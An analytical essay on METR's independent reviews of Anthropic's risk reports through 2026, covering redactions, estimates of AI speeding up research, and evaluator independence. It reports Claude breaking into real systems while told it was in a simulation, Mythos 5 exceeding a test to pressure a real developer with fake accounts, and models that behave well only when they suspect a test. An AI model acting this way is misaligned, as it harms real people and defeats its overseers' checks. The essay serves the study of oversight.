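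This was a sensible inference. A fault found another way is rather like a seeded fault, because it shows that the check can miss faults of that kind. It doesn't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many other faults there were.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was confident partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This was useful evidence that didn't depend on Anthropic's tests, but an evaluator can't have it before a model's release, and it covers only incidents that somebody has noticed.

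In May, METR was harsher about the evidence on automated research, which included the survey with the miscounted answer. It also objected to the survey's framing of questions and its coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's wider argument also had a gap, since AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of the work itself. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

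A reader can't spot a wrong count in a total, and one wrong answer matters more in a small survey. But I wouldn't give the mistake much weight, because the survey would have had all its other weaknesses even with a correct count.

METR reviewed both the original and the revised versions of the March and May material, and advised readers to use its reviews of the originals. This is good practice, because a reader who saw only the corrected report and a milder review would learn little about how careful Anthropic had been at first, which they need to know before trusting its next report. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR kept its main criticism, that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

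### A break-in that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models shows how internal checks can fail one after another. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests that were supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. Claude, which had been told it was in a simulation, broke into real systems. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed at the time. A later scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents and missed a fourth.

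When Anthropic searched for incidents, it had an enormous number of files and wanted to disclose anything it found quickly, so it used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. The agent missed a whole set of them. According to Anthropic, its staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. METR had not found any problem itself and may not yet have read any of the transcripts. An outside check can evidently expose an error just by requiring the company to organize its files.

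The missing set contained a January 2026 incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR was reassured in March by the lack of major incidents with that model, a relevant one had already happened. Neither METR nor, apparently, Anthropic could take it into account, though it might not have changed METR's mind, since it happened in a test rather than in public use and Claude had been told that the systems weren't real.

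The first stage of the later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. It looked for signs such as public network addresses, so it didn't depend on an agent's idea of where to look, which protects against the original mistake. The second stage is less reassuring, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged, and many of these presumably recorded Claude's own behaviour. If Claude tends not to recognise a kind of misconduct, the agent under review and the reviewer may share that weakness. An outsider who wanted to rely on the result would benefit from rereading a random sample of the flagged transcripts.

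### September and October 2026: working from the company's files

METR's next assessments depended even more on what Anthropic supplied. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. Its main evidence was Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had access to the model for ten working days and ran a few of its own tests, only to supplement that evidence.

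If Anthropic had run its tests with a consistent flaw, most of the 212 scores could be wrong, and METR would have had to detect the flaw with its own few tests.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They ran no tests and had only the internal version of the August risk report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

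METR agreed with Anthropic but accepted little of the company's argument, which a reader could easily miss. This matters in practice because agreement that rests on a model's weakness stops applying when the next model is stronger, and Anthropic released a stronger model within weeks. Agreement based on good safeguards might last longer.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker to METR than the public evidence did. Leaving material out doesn't always make a company look better, but here it apparently did, and readers know this only because METR told them.

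Anthropic had also asked Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, to review the draft report. The model could search internal documents, Slack channels and the company's code for anything the draft left out or misrepresented, and it finished in 24 minutes, The Next Web reported. Its review opened by disclosing the model's conflict of interest. The review could be quite useful for finding omissions, because the model had access to records that Jurkovic and colleagues never saw. But it is very weak evidence that Mythos 5 is safe, since a misaligned model would have a strong incentive to approve the report.

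Some of METR's work does not start from a company's documents. For example, METR has red-teamed the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, which means it attacked those systems to look for weaknesses.

### November 2026: much more access, much less to show

By the time of the October review, METR had begun an assessment with far better access. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could still refuse individual requests.

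METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps to build a better one sooner, AI could advance faster than people can check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's rate of improvement was about twice what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program can often grade, and may not hold for messier work.

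The estimate is quite uncertain. On a scale that combines many benchmarks, METR calculated an increase of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it, and its team didn't all agree.

METR mostly relied on the company for the raw numbers and then did its own analysis, which goes further than accepting a conclusion but not as far as running new tests on the models. It gave different kinds of internal evidence different weight. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, and METR treated this as very loose evidence. It was much more confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. Its estimate that AI accounted for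 about 80% of the speed-up, which it presented as a guess, falls between these two in confidence.

The private files also showed how a true statement can mislead. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought that estimate was probably too high, but also considered it plausible that the real factor was above 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

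An evaluator who checked only whether the public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate would have passed it, even though most readers would have imagined a figure well below 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. No earlier review had come so close to disputing a conclusion that would matter to Anthropic's plans.

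### What readers lose through redaction

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its broad conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

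The company's rights over METR's text have varied a good deal:

| Publication | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review the text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| September 2026 | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final wording |
| October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any of it | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
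| November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto under new terms it announced in October. A veto is the stronger power, but readers of the October review could at least see METR's full reasoning. In November, METR was freer to publish, but readers saw less of the evidence.

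Redaction did little harm in 2025. Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions in Anthropic's risk report, and METR found them small and justified, naming the few that affected its assessment. Redaction is a bigger problem when evaluators assess research speed, because the evidence that best explains why Anthropic's research got faster is also what its rivals would most like to have. So redaction will tend to remove the most informative material first, even if the company acts in good faith.

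Much of the hidden evidence was also open to several interpretations. A competent stranger would probably have got the same number as METR from a simple count, but METR's staff disagreed among themselves about this evidence, and Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain how to put it together. Another evaluator with the same files might well have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5. Auditors' rules call for more direct checking where a task needs more judgement, but redaction makes this impossible for everyone outside.

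### When the model may recognise the test

Even an evaluator with complete access can't assume that a model will behave in real use as it did in a test. Many recent models can often tell, or at least suspect, that someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every test and still cause trouble afterwards.

In its first review, METR raised the concern that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without its written reasoning ever showing it, and that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out. METR raised the issue again in March. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed it among the limitations.

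Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 cases and sees no violations. Normally, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the model commits violations in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and always behaves well when it suspects one, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't. Those 40 clean cases can rule out only violation rates above about 7%.

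This is the worst case. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and can believe it without acting differently. If suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, all 1,000 cases count. The real number is somewhere between these extremes, and counting how often a model suspects a test doesn't show where.

Believing that nothing is real does not always make a model behave better. In the four break-ins, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and it attacked real systems.

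Two overseers can also agree on a result without knowing how far to rely on it. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found that newer models behaved better. But they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should largely carry over to real use if it comes from training, but it may not if the models behaved better because they were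 aware of being tested.

Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for layered oversight because it can affect every layer that relies on tests. A company, METR and a government institute could be independent organisations running different tests, but if the model recognises all of the tests, their errors will still be correlated, and repeating the company's tests won't help.

Records of real use are better evidence than tests, since they show the model in situations that look less like a test. But the company holds those records and decides who can read them, so evaluators depend more on the company for access when they can trust tests less.

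### The dispute over whom to rely on

Anthropic wants to give a few evaluators deep access and have them publish only part of what they learn. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as its own staff do and to give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

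METR's work supports part of this argument. METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning when it had only a report to read. Eleven weeks of access let it show that the public version gave a misleading impression of the company's research speed, which I doubt anyone could have shown from published material.

Others put more weight on publication. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, has argued for published evidence. Readers who have the evidence can disagree with METR as well as with Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, calls for expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. If others can repeat a test, they don't need to take the evaluator's word for the result. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models.

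Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to the criticism of the November redactions. He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument has merit, because faster AI research is the danger METR was measuring. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work.

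A second evaluator could settle some of this without publication. For example, the UK institute could read the same confidential files and write down its own estimate before seeing METR's. If it also arrived at about 2, the public would have a good reason to trust the figure, even without seeing the evidence. The drawback is that a few more people would know Anthropic's secrets.

All this assumes that METR is a suitable evaluator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, for several reasons. METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and the rules for accountants would probably bar some of them from auditing their friends. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free tokens for using their models, which would otherwise cost a lot of money. Some of its funding came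 through a RAND programme backed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR also has no legal powers, so Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

METR discloses much of this itself. It acknowledges the social ties and shared office building that SE Gyges objects to, and describes the free tokens as significant. It says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR said that its need for good relationships with the companies had shaped its process. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but they don't remove the conflict of interest.

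SE Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, its argument about misalignment far from adequate, and its public account of research speed an understatement. METR is unlikely to have written this if it only wanted to please Anthropic. SE Gyges also suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof.

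The objection about authority is much stronger. METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict in all of these reviews. We'd expect this if the risk was low, but also if METR criticised freely and avoided only the one conclusion that would stop Anthropic from launching a product. We can't tell from the record which is true, because METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous and see what happened next.

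There was also far too little staff time to watch a company of thousands. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which was enough to answer one well-chosen question.

Close social ties could also lead to correlated errors, a harm that SE Gyges doesn't stress. People who work in the same building and read the same papers may come to worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones, even if they are all honest. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, might help because they come from different fields.

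Accreditation is another possible remedy. Brundage and colleagues propose an auditor of auditors, a body that would check an evaluator's competence and conflicts of interest so that readers wouldn't have to judge METR for themselves. Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, has also argued for accreditation. Firms like hers would probably gain from it, which is a reason to examine the details closely but doesn't make the idea wrong. A greater difficulty is that the field hasn't agreed on standards for an accreditor to apply. Standards taken from accounting might exclude METR's staff for their friendships and admit firms that know much less about AI. An accreditor could also have fully approved METR without doing anything about the November redactions.

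### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post.

That order is odd, because the auditors must be in place a month before the standards they would presumably check companies against. An auditor hired in December could help a company prepare but couldn't yet report on whether it complies.

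The commitment also leaves the word "auditor" vague. Anthropic says it will work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could mean an auditor that spends months verifying a company's records or an evaluator that runs a few tests on a finished model. The terms made public so far don't specify how much an auditor must see, how financially independent of the company it must be, or how much it must publish.

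All five of METR's reviews might therefore satisfy the pledge, including the one for which METR had only Anthropic's report. An engagement at the lowest of the four assurance levels, in which the auditor accepts most of what the company says, might also satisfy it. A company that wanted to do the minimum could choose this level and still truthfully say that it had an external auditor.
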